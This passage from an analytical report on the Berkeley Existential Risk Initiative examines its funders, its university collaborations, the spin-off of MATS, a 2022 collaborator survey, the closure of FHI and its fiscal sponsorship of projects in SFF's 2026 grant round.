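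| 2024 | $5.76 million | $7.57 million | $4.31 million |

### Who paid

SFF became one of BERI's funders. By July 2022 it had given BERI more than $1.6 million, including the $247,000 for work with CHAI, according to the EA Forum's wiki. This was nearly as much as BERI had paid to start SFF. Open Philanthropy had given BERI more than $3.3 million. The wiki lists Tallinn's gifts separately from SFF's, but he paid for many of the grants that SFF's process recommended, so the two sources are hard to distinguish.

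Later gifts are harder to trace. Between 2020 and 2024, the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which holds SFF's account, gave BERI $12.9 million of the $19.6 million in grants that Grantable found in American tax filings. This money cannot all be credited to SFF, because the foundation holds money for many donors. In 2025, for example, it passed on a $3.6 million gift from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), according to MATS's *Financial Transparency*. BERI names donors only with their permission, so its own list does not establish how much came from SFF.

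Donors specified how BERI should use much of its money. In 2021 Founders Pledge, a charity through which entrepreneurs give, sent BERI $1.6 million for CSER, FHI, CHAI, the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, research engineers, and Trager and Barnhart's work on AI governance. At the end of that year, donor restrictions applied to 80 per cent of BERI's net assets. Open Philanthropy's gifts for general support were small by comparison, at $150,000 in January 2020 and $100,000 later. Larks had hoped that BERI would keep money focused on the mission better than direct grants might, but donors apparently decided much of the spending themselves.

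### More groups, and one very large programme

BERI had nine university partners at the end of 2020, 14 in January 2022 and 37 in early 2024. In 2023, it took on twice as many new collaborators as in any previous year. Different parts of BERI's 2026 home page put the number of groups and projects it has supported at over 105, over 115 and more than 150. These are running totals that include projects outside universities, so they are not comparable with the 37 partners BERI had in 2024.

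The number of partners is a rather poor measure of BERI's work. In 2024 BERI spent $3.73 million on its main university collaborations and $197,000 on trial ones, according to Siviq. The trials were smaller and more exploratory by design, and many of them together could cost less than employing two engineers.

BERI's spending on university groups grew from $1.83 million in 2021 to $3.93 million in 2024. The total support since 2017 reported in its calls for new collaborators also rose, from over $1 million in 2020 to over $4 million in 2022 (BERI, 2022) and over $6 million in 2023 (elizabethcooper and sawyer, 2023). BERI's home page gives a much larger figure, more than $33 million in programme spending since 2017, which presumably includes the old grants programme.

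The biggest cause of BERI's growth was the ML Alignment Theory Scholars programme (MATS), in which newcomers to AI safety spend ten weeks doing research with experienced mentors. It came out of BERI's work with the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, one of the six trial collaborations of 2020. In April 2022 Open Philanthropy recommended about $1.01 million to BERI for the second group of scholars. In 2023 MATS cost $3.72 million, more than half of BERI's spending, and the programme's two co-directors were BERI employees. Travel was the largest item in BERI's accounts that year, at $1.57 million, probably because so many scholars had to travel to Berkeley.

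MATS then became a separate charity. BERI gave it $1.52 million in 2024 and $450,000 in March 2025. Four months later, MATS received a single payment of $11.8 million from Coefficient Giving, more than BERI had spent in any year up to 2024. BERI had helped develop an organisation that outgrew it. This was different from getting a professor's contract signed quickly, and Larks's case for supporting universities did not include it.

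The separation added to BERI's reported grants, which rose to $2.54 million in 2024, well above the 2020 figure. About 60 per cent of that was the money for MATS, so the rise does not mean BERI had gone back to grantmaking. BERI also passed $250,000 each to Stanford University and the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, and gave small prizes to individuals abroad.

Larks worried in 2020 that BERI was close to a one-man operation, and it had only one full-time core employee until it hired a second in 2023. The filings show many more staff, 30 in 2023, but most of them evidently worked for MATS or particular research groups. Elizabeth Cooper became executive director in 2024, and BERI spent more that year than ever before, so it seems to have survived the change Larks had worried about.

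### What the collaborators reported

In January 2022 BERI sent an anonymous survey to 58 people it had helped, with at least one from each of its 14 university collaborations. It chose mostly recent clients, including 47 it had helped in 2021, and added some people who had worked closely with it earlier. It received 28 replies.

Respondents said that, on average, 35 per cent of their projects depended on BERI and that it made another 54 per cent quicker or easier. It made neither kind of difference to the remaining 11 per cent or so. Only 23 people answered a question about harm. Of these, 22 said that BERI had not slowed down or complicated any of their projects, and one said that it had done so to 20 per cent of theirs.

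Respondents commented warmly on BERI and often praised its quick replies. One was unsure whether they could have set up an organisation without BERI. The complaints were fairly mild. One respondent found BERI's advice good about 90 per cent of the time, and another had lost BERI's help after leaving a group and had to switch providers.

Researchers can reliably report part of BERI's counterfactual effect, because they know when a university refused to sign a contract or took four months over it. They are less reliable about what they would have done without BERI. A professor who could not hire an assistant through BERI might have found a student, gone to another charity, or dropped the project for a better one. Researchers also had a reason to be generous, since the help was free and BERI used the results to attract new collaborators. Anonymity removes the awkwardness of criticising BERI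 directly, but respondents who wanted the service to continue still had an interest in a good result.

The choice of recipients and the low response rate also affect the 35 per cent figure. If the 30 people who did not reply had all answered zero, it would fall to 17 per cent. That is a harsh assumption, but people BERI had helped little were probably less likely to fill in its survey.

The averages are also flawed, as BERI itself pointed out, because they give each person equal weight regardless of how many projects that person had. Suppose one researcher had ten projects, only one of which depended on BERI, and another had a single project that also depended on it. They would answer 10 per cent and 100 per cent, for an average of 55 per cent, but only two of the 11 projects, or 18 per cent, would have been impossible without BERI.

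The survey is decent evidence that BERI saved researchers time, but weaker evidence for the 35 per cent figure. It also counts a new research organisation and a website repair as one project each. The displacement argument depends on what BERI's donors would otherwise have done with the money, which researchers could not know. BERI could learn more by following up with the groups it narrowly rejected in its open calls. If most of them soon found another way to hire their assistants, BERI's help would look less essential.

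### The closure of FHI

FHI, one of BERI's three original partners, shut down on 16 April 2024. According to its closing statement, Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy froze FHI's fundraising and hiring starting in 2020, and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining staff's contracts.

BERI could get around some of this, because a university's hiring freeze does not stop an American charity from paying a contractor. The Founders Pledge money of 2021 was partly for FHI. BERI's European programme that year cost $418,000 and involved 77 people, though these figures include groups outside Oxford. But BERI could not renew Oxford contracts or offer Oxford posts, so more money or faster purchasing would not have saved the institute once the faculty had decided to let the contracts lapse.

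BERI offered a remedy for slow administration, not for a university that no longer wanted the group, so it would be unfair to call FHI's closure a failure of BERI's. Its support may well have kept FHI productive for longer during the freeze, but there is no good evidence of how much it helped. GovAI left Oxford in 2021, continued after FHI closed, and received a grant in SFF's latest round. Outside support seems to work best where a university is slow but reasonably friendly, and a group facing anything worse probably needs to leave.

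### Holding money for other projects

BERI has since added fiscal sponsorship to its work with universities. It receives a sponsored project's money, keeps the accounts, employs people and handles the legal requirements. BERI may be earning fees from this. It reported in its filings no income from "program services" in 2021, but $280,000 in 2023 and $673,000 in 2024. That label is vague, so some of the money could have come from other work.

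Sponsorship has made BERI a prominent name in SFF's grant lists. The Survival and Flourishing Fund expects its 2026 main round to distribute $63.64 million, more than double the top of its original estimate and over 30 times as much as its first open round in 2019. BERI is the receiving charity for seven entries:

| Project | Firm amount | Matching pledge | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford China Policy Lab | $1,395,000 | $206,000 | $1,601,000 |
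| ILINA Program | $121,000 | $459,000 | $580,000 |
| BERI itself | $549,000 | | $549,000 |
| GreenEarth | $378,000 | $82,000 | $460,000 |
| Existential Risk Laboratory, University of Chicago | $329,000 | | $329,000 |
| Conflict Superintelligence Institute | $186,000 | $39,000 | $225,000 |
| BERI's collaboration with CLTC, a cybersecurity centre at UC Berkeley | $57,000 | | $57,000 |
| Total | $3,015,000 | $786,000 | $3,801,000 |

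BERI is due to receive about $3.8 million, or 6 per cent of the round, if the matching pledges are counted in full. Only $549,000 of this is for BERI's own general support. A further $3.2 million is for five other organisations and research groups, and BERI cannot freely redirect that money to projects it prefers.

Tallinn is no longer the main source. Of the $3.0 million in firm money, about $2.1 million comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook whose fortune also funds much of Coefficient Giving's work. BERI used to apply separately to Open Philanthropy and SFF, and it now gets money from the principal backers of both through one process. This is convenient, but a bad result in a single round could now cost BERI more than before.

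In 2018 BERI decided which charities and individuals should get Tallinn's money. In the 2026 round SFF's assessors and the two donors chose which projects to fund, although the cheques go to BERI, whose volunteer president is still Critch. BERI decides which projects to take on, and American law requires it, as a fiscal sponsor, to keep control of the money and make sure that it serves a charitable purpose. But a project that BERI turns down can look for another sponsor. In the same round a charity called Ashgro is the recipient for six entries, and MIRI receives the money for AI Impacts. Most of the $3.2 million would probably have reached the same projects without BERI.
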